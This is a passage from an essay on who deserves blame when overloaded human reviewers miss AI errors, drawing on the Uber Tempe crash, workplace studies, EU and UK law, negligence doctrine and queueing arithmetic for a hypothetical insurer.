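The NTSB also criticised several of the company's decisions:

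- In autumn 2017 Uber cut the number of people in each test car from two to one, which allowed it to run more cars.
- It could check on drivers through a camera in the car but rarely did, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this driver's recordings before the crash.
- It had already caught 18 drivers breaking its ban on phones between April 2017 and February 2018, so it had reason to expect distraction.
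- It switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving. In simulations of the crash, that braking system avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations and slowed the car to under 10 miles an hour in the other three.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) described long periods of distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said the actions of both the software and the driver were symptoms of an ineffective safety culture, according to IndustryWeek's *Uber Self-Driving Car Unit’s Safety Culture Slammed by NTSB* (2019).

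Prosecutors charged the backup driver with negligent homicide but declined to charge Uber, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Her lawyers said she had been looking at a work messaging program on a company phone while a show played on her own phone. They also argued that a crash was bound to happen eventually once Uber had put her in the car alone. The prosecutor replied that her one job was to keep her eyes on the road. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and was sentenced to three years' supervised probation, according to the Superior Court of Arizona's *Sentencing Order* (2023).

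The case only partly fits Elish's concept. The driver had enough control to prevent the death if she had been watching, so she probably deserved some blame. The NTSB's "probable cause" isn't a moral verdict, because the board looks for ways to prevent accidents and doesn't assign fault. Uber had to stop testing in Arizona, but only the driver faced criminal charges. Managers had made several of the decisions that left her attention as the last safeguard.

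The driver also had too little to do for long stretches and could have looked up at any moment, whereas the insurer's reviewer has too much to do all day and has no way to make more time.

### Workplace assistants in Finland

A moral crumple zone can form before anything goes wrong. Choroszewicz spent two and a half years observing AI projects in two Finnish organisations, including three generative AI tools for administrative and frontline work, and identified five ways the burden of making such tools safe falls on their users. Organisations assume that users will check the output and be liable for it. They give users immature tools marketed as "sparring buddies". They leave users to learn by trial and error, and tell them little about how the developers built the tools. The tools' mistakes also sound convincing, so users have to stay on guard all the time.

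Together, these practices shield the tools from wider scrutiny, because a tool appears to work when users catch its mistakes, and users appear careless when they don't. A study of three tools can't show how often this happens elsewhere, but it suggests that a company can set someone up to take the blame before any accident or dispute has occurred.

### Why overload can excuse a miss

The case for excusing the insurer's reviewer has three premises and a conclusion:

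1. People deserve blame for missing an error only if they could have known about it and could have stopped it.
2. Reviewers who get too many items an hour can't do this for many of the errors they sign.
3. An organisation that assumes reviewers can catch every error ignores this, and blames whoever signed.
4. So it blames people who don't deserve it, and overlooks those who set the workload.

The first premise doesn't require the reviewer to have known about the error. If she had plenty of time to read the file and didn't bother, she deserves blame for not knowing.

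Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, give a more exact version of this premise. They say that a person who oversees an AI system is effective only if they meet four conditions:

- causal power: they can make a real difference to the system or its effects, which a stop button that doesn't work would not give them
- epistemic access: they know enough about the situation, including what could go wrong and how to prevent it
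- self-control: they can choose any of the available actions and carry it out, which requires them to be able to pay attention
- fitting intentions: they want to do the job properly

On this account, anyone who meets the first three conditions (power, knowledge and self-control) is morally responsible, and anyone who also meets the fourth, wanting to do the job properly, is effective. If a reviewer wants to do the job properly but isn't effective, she must lack at least one of the first three, so she isn't morally responsible. An employer therefore can't consistently say that its reviewer tried her best, that her workload made her review ineffective, and that she is morally responsible for what she missed.

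Sterz and colleagues add that time pressure can reduce knowledge and, in extreme cases, causal power, while exhaustion reduces self-control. Boredom can also reduce self-control, if a job is so uneventful that a normal person's mind would wander. This might excuse a safety driver who was staring blankly at the road, but it's a weaker excuse for one who had started a television show.

The conditions come in degrees, and how much of each is enough depends on the task. A reviewer might need only 86 seconds for a simple claim with a clear photograph. To see how far overload excuses the insurer's reviewer, suppose that every claim needs the full three minutes and that she checks as many as she can. In six hours she can check 120 drafts and has to sign the other 130 unread. At a base rate of 2%, 5 of the 250 drafts are wrong on an average day. If her careful checks catch 70% of errors, her results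 over 20 working days are:

| | Wrong drafts | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked properly | 48 | 34 | 14 |
| Signed unread | 52 | 0 | 52 |
| Total | 100 | 34 | 66 |

Of the 66 errors the reviewer missed, even a perfect checker working at her speed would have missed 52. A manager who counts all 66 as her failures wrongly assumes that she could have caught every error.

The second premise is therefore true of most of her misses. Overload limits how many drafts she can check properly, but she may still be able to choose which ones. If she spends her 120 checks on the easiest approvals and signs the refusals unread, she could deserve some blame for that choice.

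She would have no such excuse if the company gave her only 120 drafts a day and she spent the afternoon watching television. She would have the time, the information and the power to reject drafts, so she would deserve blame for errors that a proper check would have found. But a missed error alone wouldn't prove she was careless, since someone who checked all 120 drafts properly would still miss about 14 errors a month. The manager would need evidence of what she did, like the video and phone records in the Tempe case.

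The conclusion also depends on an unstated premise that the people who set the workload had the knowledge and control the reviewer lacked. At the insurer, they had both. Reviewing a thousand drafts at three minutes each takes 50 hours, so anyone who knows those figures can see that four people working six hours each will not finish.

### When people feel responsible

Reviewers may blame themselves even if nobody else does. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested how the number of options people have affects how responsible they feel. The analysis covers 274 people who each watched ten short videos from a simulated delivery drone. In each video, an alarm signalled a problem, such as bad weather, and six possible actions appeared ten seconds later. Participants had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all.

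An AI system greyed out the actions it classed as unsafe, leaving participants with six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on their group. The correct action was always available in the first nine rounds, but in the last round every action led to a crash. Participants then rated their agreement with statements about their own responsibility on a scale from 1 to 7.

Participants with only one option felt less responsible than those with two, four or six. They also felt they had known less and had contributed less to the crash. Felt responsibility did not differ significantly among the groups with two, four and six options. The group with one option made the best and fastest decisions. Participants could always reject every action, but did so in under 2% of decisions, probably because doing nothing wouldn't have saved the drone.

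Since nobody could prevent the last crash, the participants with several options may have felt responsible for something they couldn't control. But they had also made more mistakes in the earlier rounds and may have been thinking of those.

The insurer's reviewers can approve, rewrite or reject every draft, no matter how many they get. If they react as these participants did, they may feel responsible for errors they had no time to find. The experiment can't confirm this, because every group had the same seven seconds. Its participants also weren't expert drone pilots, and no real drone was at stake.

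Faas and colleagues warn that designers could exploit the result by offering choices that make no real difference. A company could make its reviewers feel more responsible by adding a button that has no effect, so a reviewer's sense of guilt is poor evidence that she deserves blame.

### She accepted the job and signed

The manager could argue that the reviewer knew what the job involved when she took it, and that she put her name to the decision. Taking the job gives her duties, and signing may mean that she has to answer for the decision. But neither gives her more time, just as agreeing to look after forty patients alone doesn't let a nurse be at two bedsides at once.

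However, she does control what she says about her work. If the form reads "I have checked this decision", she knowingly makes about 130 false statements a day. She may deserve some blame for misleading customers, even if she couldn't have found the errors, and she would deserve the same blame for unread drafts that turn out to be right. She wouldn't be misleading anyone if the form read "released without individual review" instead.

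Managers who know how long a check takes, and still require a signature on every draft, deserve more of the blame. They are asking four people to make about 520 false statements a day, and they could change the form, the staffing or the number of drafts.

### She could have refused or complained

Suppose the reviewer wrote to her manager in March to say that she could check only 120 drafts a day, and the manager told her to keep signing. If she misses an error in June, most of the blame moves to the manager, because she did what she could and the manager has known about the unread drafts for three months and could have acted.

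The reviewer deserves some blame for saying nothing if her colleagues regularly report problems and the company responds well, because a complaint would have carried little risk for her and might have protected hundreds of customers. She has a much better excuse if the last person who complained lost their job. De Fine Licht argues that telling the boss that a deadline rules out proper checking is not a real option where people can't raise problems without fear of punishment.

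De Fine Licht cites a survey by Liebscher and colleagues in which workers who felt less safe speaking up also sent more poor AI output to others. The researchers questioned people only once, so the survey can't show whether fear caused the poor work. But it gives managers a reason not to treat silence as proof that the workload is manageable.

How much a reviewer is to blame also depends on the stakes. Signing an unread decision about $430 worth of spoiled food may be excusable if the reviewer would lose her job for refusing. A doctor who approved prescriptions without reading them could kill someone, and should refuse even at considerable personal sacrifice. De Fine Licht makes a similar point about an exhausted clinician who is tempted to let AI write medical notes. The clinician's exhaustion matters, but patients haven't agreed to take the risk and may not be able to bear the consequences.

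### She made an earlier choice that led to the miss

Drunk drivers may be unable to brake in time, but they still deserve blame for choosing to drink and then drive. Philosophers use the term "tracing" for the idea that someone who lacks control at the moment of a failure can deserve blame for an earlier choice that took that control away.

Tracing explains why the driver in Tempe can deserve blame even though she had only about a second to react when she looked up. She had chosen to take her attention off the road. Tracing applies equally to Uber. By the night of the crash, Uber's managers could not have saved Herzberg, but they had earlier chosen to remove the second person from the car and switch off the Volvo's automatic emergency braking.

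It can also apply to the insurer's reviewer. Suppose her manager asked in January whether 250 drafts a day was too many. She was hoping for a bonus, so she said she checked them all comfortably, and the manager dropped a plan to hire more people. In June she has no time to find the error, but that is partly her own doing. She deserves blame for hiding the problem. The manager deserves less blame than one who never asked, but still deserves some, because working out how much time she had for each draft would have cast doubt on her answer.

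Blame for an error can be traced to a person's earlier decision only if that person could have foreseen the result. If a reviewer took the job when the load was 100 drafts a day and the company later raised it to 250, blame for the errors she misses now can be traced to the company's decision to raise the load, but not to her decision to take the job.

### Someone has to answer

If overload excuses reviewers, customers may worry that nobody will answer for wrong decisions. Elish accepts that it is reasonable to hold people accountable rather than machines. But the person who answers for a mistake doesn't have to be the one closest to it, or deserve blame for it. The insurer can apologise, pay the claim and explain what went wrong without punishing the reviewer.

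In large organisations, it can be hard to find anyone who will answer for a missed error. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, use the term "ethics sinks" for arrangements in which responsibility is lost when bureaucracies adopt AI. They argue that these arrangements result from how people design the organisation, and that AI doesn't make them inevitable. If so, an organisation can avoid them, for example by naming an executive who answers for the error rate of the whole pipeline.

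A manager can be to blame for an error without the reviewer being any less to blame. According to Sterz and colleagues, several people are morally responsible for the same risk if each had enough power, knowledge and self-control. The reviewer who lied about her workload and a manager who ignored obvious evidence of it could both deserve serious blame.

A more practical version of the objection is that people take more care if they know they will have to answer for their mistakes. Sterz and colleagues agree that this can make reviewers more attentive, but warn that having to justify rejections can also discourage them from rejecting anything. And a reviewer given 50 hours of checking to do in 24 hours cannot finish it, however motivated they are.

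### What the people who send AI output owe reviewers

A reviewer's workload depends partly on the people who send her things to check. De Fine Licht writes about "workslop", AI-generated work that looks adequate but lacks the substance a task needs. In Liebscher and colleagues' survey of full-time American desk workers, 52.5% said they had sent AI-generated work that they considered low-effort, low-quality or unhelpful. In the previous month, 37.6% had received some, and these recipients estimated that dealing with it took them an average of about 3.3 hours a month.

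Recipients often assume that the sender was lazy, but de Fine Licht points out that a bad document doesn't show how hard anyone worked on it. A conscientious person with too little time or training can produce the same text as someone who made no effort. The article therefore judges the act of sending by four features of the burden it places on others:

- how serious the burden is
- whether the sender could reasonably have avoided it
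- whether it would have arisen anyway, without AI
- whether the benefits are important enough to justify it, given that the reason not to harm someone is generally stronger than the reason to produce an equal benefit

If a worker could have checked AI output but saves thirty minutes by sending it unchecked, and a colleague then spends an hour correcting it, the worker has wronged the colleague. Sending poor output can be permissible if the harm is small, working conditions make it hard to avoid, or the team has agreed to exchange rough drafts. In rare cases it may even be required, when nothing else would prevent a greater harm and it poses no grave risk to outsiders.

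AI can also make it easier for senders to overlook the burden. De Fine Licht cites experiments by Köbis and colleagues in which people were more willing to let a machine cheat for them when they could give it a vague goal instead of explicit instructions. The comparison is imperfect because most people who send workslop aren't trying to cheat, but someone who types "draft the report" may likewise not feel that they chose its errors.

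At the insurer, no employee writes the drafts, so these duties fall on the people who run the AI system and decide what it sends to reviewers. If they know that the system often misreads a certain type of policy, they shouldn't keep sending those drafts and rely on reviewers to catch the mistakes. That adds serious and avoidable work to a job that already takes more hours than the reviewers have.

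A reviewer who signs off on AI output also sends it to a customer. Customers haven't agreed to receive rough drafts, and some can't wait for a correction. Sending them refusals the reviewer hasn't read can therefore be wrong even if the reviewer doesn't deserve blame. Managers usually have more power to prevent this, since they set the workload and deadlines, decide how to judge performance and choose who does the checking. De Fine Licht concludes that they will often bear more responsibility than workers, although tight budgets or orders from above may partly excuse them too.

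## What the law asks of human review

Several laws now require a person to check an AI system's decisions, or impose extra duties on a company if nobody does. They describe in some detail what a reviewer should be able to do, but don't specify how much time the reviewer needs.

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed rules, but they cover only systems it classes as high-risk. These include some used in hiring, education, credit scoring, public administration and medicine. The only insurance systems on the list are those that assess risks or set prices for life and health cover, so the rules probably don't apply to a system that drafts decisions on claims for spoiled food. To see what they would require, suppose the insurer also has four people check 1,000 AI-drafted health insurance quotes a day. A proper check again takes three minutes, and each reviewer again has only 1.44 minutes per quote.

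### Duties of providers and deployers

The Act separates the provider, which develops an AI system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it. The provider's duties appear in the European Commission's *Article 14*. It must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

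- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of their own possible automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular case
- stop the system safely

If a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, the deployer may not act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Article 14 doesn't require a second reviewer for any other kind of system.

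The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The deployer must also monitor the system, suspend its use if it may present a serious risk, and retain the logs it controls for at least six months. But it remains free to organise its own resources when it carries out the provider's oversight measures. The insurer would probably say that this freedom covers how many reviewers it employs. A regulator could reply that a reviewer with 1.44 minutes for a three-minute check lacks the necessary support.

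These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those for hiring or health insurance pricing, and to 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because they are part of regulated products, such as medical devices. The EU explained that technical standards and national inspection arrangements were late. Systems already in use by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The amendment also relaxed a general duty to ensure that staff understand AI, so employers now only have to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy.

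### Who has to counter automation bias

Automation bias is the only psychological bias that the AI Act mentions, and Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, know of no earlier EU law that names one. They argue that the Act's division of duties doesn't match the causes of the bias. Article 14 requires the provider, which controls the screen and the instructions, to enable reviewers to be aware of the bias. But workload, training and tiredness also affect it, and these depend mostly on the deployer.

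A provider could also interpret the duty as requiring only a warning. The insurer's reviewers might read each morning that people tend to trust computers too much, and then have 86 seconds to review each quote. Laux and Ruschemeier reject this interpretation because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, and a warning that changes nobody's behaviour is not effective. They also think deployers share the duty, since the "competence, training and support" in Article 26 only make sense when read alongside Article 14.

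It is less clear whether the law requires measures that reduce the bias without making anyone more aware of it, such as a lighter workload. For an overloaded reviewer, a lighter workload is the most important of these measures, because knowing about the bias doesn't give her more time.

Anyone enforcing the duty might have to prove that the bias occurred. One wrong approval is rarely enough proof, and re-creating the work as an experiment would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore expect courts to rely on expert psychologists, who could examine the time stamps on a reviewer's decisions. Logs showing 250 approvals in six hours would be strong evidence of a problem, even if the expert knew nothing about the reviewer's state of mind.

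It can also be unclear what an unbiased reviewer would have decided. Suppose a provider considers its hiring system fair if it selects every group at a rate at least 80% as high as that of the most successful group. The system selects four of ten men and three of ten women, a ratio of 75%, so it fails the provider's test. The employer may still judge the selection fair, since the difference is one person and EU discrimination law doesn't bind the employer to the provider's ratio. A reviewer who approves the list may be trusting the system too much or may disagree with the test.

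Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards now being prepared should refer to the latest research on automation bias. Providers, and ideally deployers, would then have to keep up with findings on its causes and remedies.

### Why compliance is hard to test

Inspectors will need a way to tell whether oversight works. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare checklists with experiments. An auditor with a checklist might ask whether overseers have had training, know about automation bias and have a stop button. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) proposes similar checks, such as confirming that a person can take control of the system at any time. The insurer could pass all of these checks, because its reviewers have taken the course and the reject button works.

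In an experiment, people would oversee the system for a set period, and researchers would count how many bad outputs those people noticed and correctly overrode. This would reveal the insurer's problem. But Langer and colleagues point out that such studies need specialists, and that results from one workplace may not hold in another. It is also unclear how often a company should repeat the studies after a software update or a change of staff. Some requirements, including fairness, have no agreed right answer to test against.

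The uncertainty may discourage small firms from using AI at all, because they can't afford a compliance department. It may also make the rules too easy to satisfy, because without concrete standards a company can defend almost any arrangement afterwards as the best one possible.

Langer and colleagues suggest running experiments when a checklist gives an unclear result. At the insurer, the checklist would give a clear but wrong result, so it wouldn't prompt an experiment. A better checklist would help, and Langer and colleagues mention a maximum duration for oversight work as one possible item. An auditor could also compare the hours of checking that the output requires with the hours the company pays for, which at the insurer are 50 and 24. This would identify reviewers who have too little time, but not those who have enough and still miss errors.

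### When a signature makes a decision human

Data protection law restricts decisions that no person makes. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 22 could cover the insurer's food claims, because a refusal determines what customers receive under their contracts.

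According to Chiodo and colleagues, lawyers used to think that any active human involvement took a decision outside Article 22. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) disagreed in December 2023 in *OQ v Land Hessen*, a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to show her its data on her and erase some of it. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

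The German court that referred the case worried that nobody would then have to explain the score. SCHUFA would have no duty to explain it because it hadn't made the decision, and the lender couldn't explain it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The CJEU held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to make a contract, the law firm Michalsons reports. Bank staff may have taken part, but a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases", according to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*. The CJEU took this description from the German court (Verfassungsblog, 2023).

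In the SCHUFA case, the CJEU interpreted the GDPR and left the dispute to the German court, which still had to consider whether a national exemption allowed the scoring. Chiodo and colleagues go further than the ruling when they write that SCHUFA violated the GDPR.

A company can therefore meet its duties under the AI Act and still make decisions that count as automated under the GDPR. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that the AI Act addresses the choices of the provider and deployer, while the CJEU looked at the whole process that led to the loan decision. A proposed amendment would no longer treat Article 22 as a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected to the amendment. Member states omitted the change from a compromise draft, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*.

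The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision results from profiling. Under the UK regulator's guidance, as Chiodo and colleagues describe it, a person should weigh up and interpret the output before applying it to anyone. The Act allows most automated decisions that don't use sensitive data, such as health records. But a company must tell people about a significant decision and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest it.

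California's privacy regulations, which took effect in January 2026, are more specific. Human involvement counts only if the reviewer:

- knows how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision
- reviews and analyses the output and any other relevant information
- has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis

If the reviewer does all this, the business avoids the duties for automated decision-making, such as offering an opt-out. Businesses that already use the technology for significant decisions must comply by 1 January 2027. The regulations don't classify decisions on insurance claims as significant, but their definition of human review is still a useful test of the insurer's process.

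If the insurer's reviewer checks 120 of her 250 daily drafts properly and signs the other 130 unread, the 130 should count as automated under all of these laws. The company records them as reviewed, but the review is nominal because signing them unread could not have changed the outcome.

If she spends 86 seconds on every draft, the answer is less certain. She knows how to interpret a draft and has the authority to change it. But if she has time to read only the AI's summary and never opens the policy or the customer's photographs, she hasn't analysed the other relevant information.

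A court shouldn't rely only on how often reviewers agree with the AI, because it would learn much more from the time they spend and the documents they open. If the insurer paid for 50 hours and its reviewers checked all 1,000 drafts properly, they would still approve 937, because most drafts are right. Reviewers who read nothing would approve all 1,000, so the agreement rate would be high in both cases.

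The insurer could instead tell customers that a machine alone decides the 520 claims its reviewers can't check each day. It would need to qualify for one of the GDPR's exceptions, perhaps by showing that automation was necessary for the contract, and have enough reviewers for the decisions that customers contest.

### The reviewer's care or the design of the review

When a decision harms someone, a court may have to decide whether anybody was negligent, that is, failed to take reasonable care. A customer with a valid insurance claim may not need to prove negligence, because an insurer that doesn't pay what it owes has broken the contract, however careful its staff were. Negligence matters more when a patient takes a drug that an AI system wrongly prescribed and a doctor approved.

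In common-law countries such as the US and UK, employers usually have to pay for their employees' negligence. But if an overloaded reviewer did everything a reasonable person could do in 86 seconds, she wasn't negligent. The victim would then have to show that the company was negligent in how it organised the review.

Courts should look at that organisation, argues Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, an article by a privacy and AI lawyer. Htin starts from a formula named after the American judge Learned Hand. A person or company is negligent if it fails to take a precaution and

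B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm and L the size of the loss. The insurer's earlier figures show why it matters whose precaution the court considers. A proper check costs 1.50 dollars and prevents an average of 6.02 dollars of harm. By leaving 520 drafts unread, the company saves 780 dollars a day in wages and allows about 3,130 dollars of harm that checks would have prevented. By this formula, the company is negligent.

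The reviewer has no spare time, so she can check one more draft only by leaving another unread. On average, skipping that draft does as much harm as the extra check prevents. A court that examined only how careful she was would find nothing wrong, even though the company could have prevented most of the harm cheaply.

Htin also describes a case in which the formula gives no useful answer. If a hospital uses AI to find tumours that doctors can't see, no amount of effort will let a doctor verify the result. The burden of checking is effectively infinite, so the doctor may not be negligent and the patient may get no compensation.

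Htin therefore wants courts to impose specific duties. Deployers would have to design review around human abilities and train people for the system's failures. For example, judges might have to write down their reasoning for a sentence before seeing an AI's risk score. If an AI system caused unexplained harm, courts would presume its developer negligent unless the developer could show that it had followed a recognised risk-management standard. Deployers and developers would have to keep monitoring the system and report its failures.

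The developer's defence may be too easy to establish. A company could document every step of a standard and still sell a system that nobody can oversee, just as the insurer could pass a checklist. Htin favours strong protection for companies that follow standards because it gives them a clear target, but such protection makes the quality of the standards crucial.

In *Humans Outside the Loop* (2024), the law professor Charlotte Tschider also proposes moving liability away from the reviewer and onto the people outside the loop who choose an AI system's data, design it and test it. These people make many of the decisions that determine whether the system is safe, but contracts and existing liability rules can protect their companies from having to pay for harm the system causes.

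Under either proposal, courts could still hold a reviewer responsible if she had enough time and didn't use it. But they would first have to examine the staffing and the software to decide how much care they could expect from her.

### Assigning responsibility and explaining the system

Changing how people and AI work together could make courts' task harder. Chiodo and colleagues claim that assigning legal responsibility and explaining how a system reached its result unavoidably trade off against each other. If a reviewer acts only at the end, it is easy to see what she did, but the machine's earlier steps may be impossible to inspect. If she and the machine exchange questions and answers throughout, the record shows more of the steps. But each answer affects the next question, so it is harder to tell whether her input or the machine's caused a mistake.

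The difficulty is real, but "unavoidable" is too strong, because the argument rests on the structure of these exchanges, without evidence from court cases that the trade-off always occurs. A final signature identifies a person, but that person may have had little control over the result, as the insurer's unread drafts show. Lawmakers could also make the deployer liable for every error, regardless of cause, which would keep responsibility clear however many messages the person and machine exchanged.

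Chiodo and colleagues offer a partial solution from British asbestos cases. Workers with mesothelioma, a deadly cancer, often couldn't prove which employer had exposed them to the fibres that caused it. Courts held each employer liable if it had materially increased the risk. They sometimes divided the damages by time, so an employer responsible for 30% of a worker's exposure paid 30%. Parliament later let workers recover the full amount from one employer, which could then seek contributions from the others.

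Courts could treat an overloaded reviewer's employer the same way. At the insurer, each reviewer misses about 66 errors a month, but would miss 30 if she had time to check every draft. The workload therefore more than doubles the errors missed, even if nobody can tell which ones a proper check would have caught. However, some legal scholars criticise the asbestos rulings because the judges relied on public policy instead of established principles of causation, so courts may be reluctant to extend them to AI.

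### No limit on the number of decisions

None of these laws sets a maximum number of decisions per reviewer or a minimum time per decision. The requirement in Article 26 to give reviewers "necessary support" comes closest, and the European Commission could explain what it means for staffing in the guidelines it has to write on the article. Data protection law puts some indirect pressure on companies to limit workloads, since review by an overloaded person may not count as human involvement. The threat of a negligence claim may do the same, but only if courts examine the workload. Ordinary limits on working hours don't help someone who has too many decisions to make each hour. Lawmakers can set numerical limits, as US regulators have done for the cervical slides a person may screen in a day.

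## Measuring how much work a reviewer can do well

To limit how many decisions a reviewer may make, someone first has to find out how many that person can check properly. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, a theoretical paper about institutions such as patent offices and scientific journals, states the basic condition as an inequality:

V × L ≤ C

The review load is V × L, where V is the number of items to review in a period and L is the time a reviewer needs to check one item properly. The review capacity, C, is the time reviewers have in that period. At the imaginary insurer, 1,000 drafts a day at three minutes each make a daily load of 50 hours, and the capacity is 24 hours.

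When reviewers have more work than they can do well, they either leave some items unread or check each one less thoroughly. Naito cites research on patent examiners, who get less time per application when they are promoted. After a promotion, they searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less likely to be valid. They had gained experience by then, so lack of skill is an unlikely explanation.

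### What goes into the time for each item

Naito divides L into triage, judgement and response. Triage means working out what kind of statement the reviewer is looking at. A thermometer reading is always a temperature, but a paragraph from a language model may contain a fact, an inference, an opinion or a calculation, and each needs a different test. Judgement means applying the test. Response means doing whatever has to follow, such as correcting a draft or writing reasons for a rejection.

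Suppose the insurer's three minutes are split, on average, into 30 seconds of triage, 90 of judgement and 60 of response. Most drafts need no response, but the 63 that reviewers would flag in a full check take about 16 minutes each to sort out. Naito argues that a more accurate AI doesn't reduce the time spent on triage or response, and reduces judgement time mainly because reviewers skip checks. The claim about response is nearly true for the insurer. If the AI made only 5 mistakes a day instead of 20, reviewers would still flag about 53 drafts, most of them correct, and the average response time would fall only from 60 seconds to 51.

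An average can also hide large differences between items. The insurer's 50 hours might be made up like this:

| Type of claim | Drafts a day | Minutes each | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 700 | 1.5 | 17.5 |
| Ordinary | 250 | 5 | 20.8 |
| Disputed | 50 | 14 | 11.7 |

A reviewer who took all 50 disputed claims would have almost two days' work, while a colleague with 50 simple ones would finish in 75 minutes. To compare their workloads, the insurer has to give each type of claim a weight. It could estimate the weights by comparing recorded review times with things that are easy to count, such as pages and photographs. Naito cites a study of more than 200,000 applications to the European Patent Office, which found that applications took longer to examine when they had more patent claims, the numbered statements of what a patent covers. But nobody has tested a score that combines several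 such counts against actual review times.

### Why a queue needs slack

Long queues can form even when load is slightly below capacity, because work arrives unevenly. A storm may bring 300 claims in an hour, and reviewers can't use the previous day's idle time to handle them.

The simplest model has one reviewer. Items arrive at random at an average rate λ, the reviewer can complete them at an average rate μ, and the time for each check varies randomly. The reviewer is busy for a share ρ = λ/μ of the time. Over a long period, the number of items present must rise from n to n + 1 as often as it falls back. The chance of finding n + 1 items is therefore ρ times the chance of finding n. Adding up all the possibilities gives an average of ρ/(1 − ρ) items, including the one under review. A new arrival has to wait for all of them:

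average wait = average checking time × ρ / (1 − ρ)

At 80% use the wait is 0.8/0.2, or 4 times the checking time. At 95% it is 0.95/0.05, or 19 times:

| Share of time the reviewer is busy | Wait, as a multiple of checking time | Wait if a check takes three minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 3 minutes |
| 80% | 4 | 12 minutes |
| 90% | 9 | 27 minutes |
| 95% | 19 | 57 minutes |
| 99% | 99 | about 5 hours |

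Items wait less when reviewers share a queue, because each item goes to whoever is free first. With four reviewers, the same assumptions give a wait of about 2 minutes at 80% use and 13 minutes at 95%. Waits are also shorter if every check takes the same time, and longer if a few checks take very long. But in all these cases the wait rises steeply as use approaches 100%.

A customer can wait an hour for a decision about spoiled food, but a developer whose coding agent has stopped for approval is less patient. In both cases, the greater danger is that reviewers who see a long queue will check faster to shorten it.

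To check every draft, the insurer needs at least 50 hours of review a day, which takes nine people working six hours each. They would be busy 93% of the time. To keep that at or below 80%, the insurer needs 62.5 hours of reviewer time available a day, which takes 11 people. They could use the spare time to explain rejections or look into patterns of error, which there would be no time for in a full schedule.

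With four reviewers, load is more than twice capacity, and the formula no longer applies because the queue keeps growing. If they check every draft properly, 520 are left over each day. After five days the backlog is 2,600 drafts, more than five days' work even if no new ones arrive. The insurer has no visible backlog only because its reviewers sign the excess drafts unread.

### When volume keeps growing

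Hiring can solve the insurer's present problem. But if load keeps growing by a constant percentage, Naito shows that a fixed increase in capacity only delays overload. Let W₀ be the load today and g its annual growth rate. After t years the load is W₀(1 + g)<sup>t</sup>. If capacity stays at C₀, load reaches it when W₀(1 + g)<sup>t</sup> = C₀. Taking logarithms gives:

t = ln(C₀/W₀) / ln(1 + g)

Doubling capacity adds ln 2 to the numerator, so at 30% annual growth in load it delays overload by ln 2 / ln 1.3 = 0.693 / 0.262, or 2.6 years. A second doubling adds another 2.6 years but costs twice as much. An insurer with 9 reviewers would pay nine more salaries for the first doubling and another 18 for the second. Even a permanent 95% cut in load would delay overload by only 11.4 years.

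Slower growth has a larger effect, because the growth rate is in the denominator. If growth fell from 30% to 15%, the time left before overload would be 1.9 times as long, whatever it was before. This is why Naito favours caps on submissions over hiring more reviewers.

The figure of 2.6 years is exact only if capacity is otherwise flat. An organisation that starts with twice the capacity it needs and adds 15% of that starting capacity every year has about 4.7 years before overload. Load still overtakes capacity, because compound growth eventually exceeds growth by a fixed amount. If capacity instead grows by the same percentage as load, the organisation never becomes overloaded.

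Naito considers that kind of growth unrealistic for trained people and assumes that AI tools for reviewers would bring only a limited, one-off gain. That assumption is open to question, because tools that improved every year might keep reducing the time per check, and load could then stop growing even as volume rose. This would help only if the faster checks were as good as the slower ones.

A more accurate AI doesn't remove the problem either. In one of Naito's examples, AI triples the number of applications to an agency while better screening halves the error rate. The agency then approves one and a half times as many harmful applications as before.

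The result applies best where anyone may submit, people are held responsible for errors, and no mechanical test can establish what is correct. The insurer only partly fits these conditions, because its volume of claims depends mainly on its customers and the weather. It can also decide whether to use AI for more kinds of claim.

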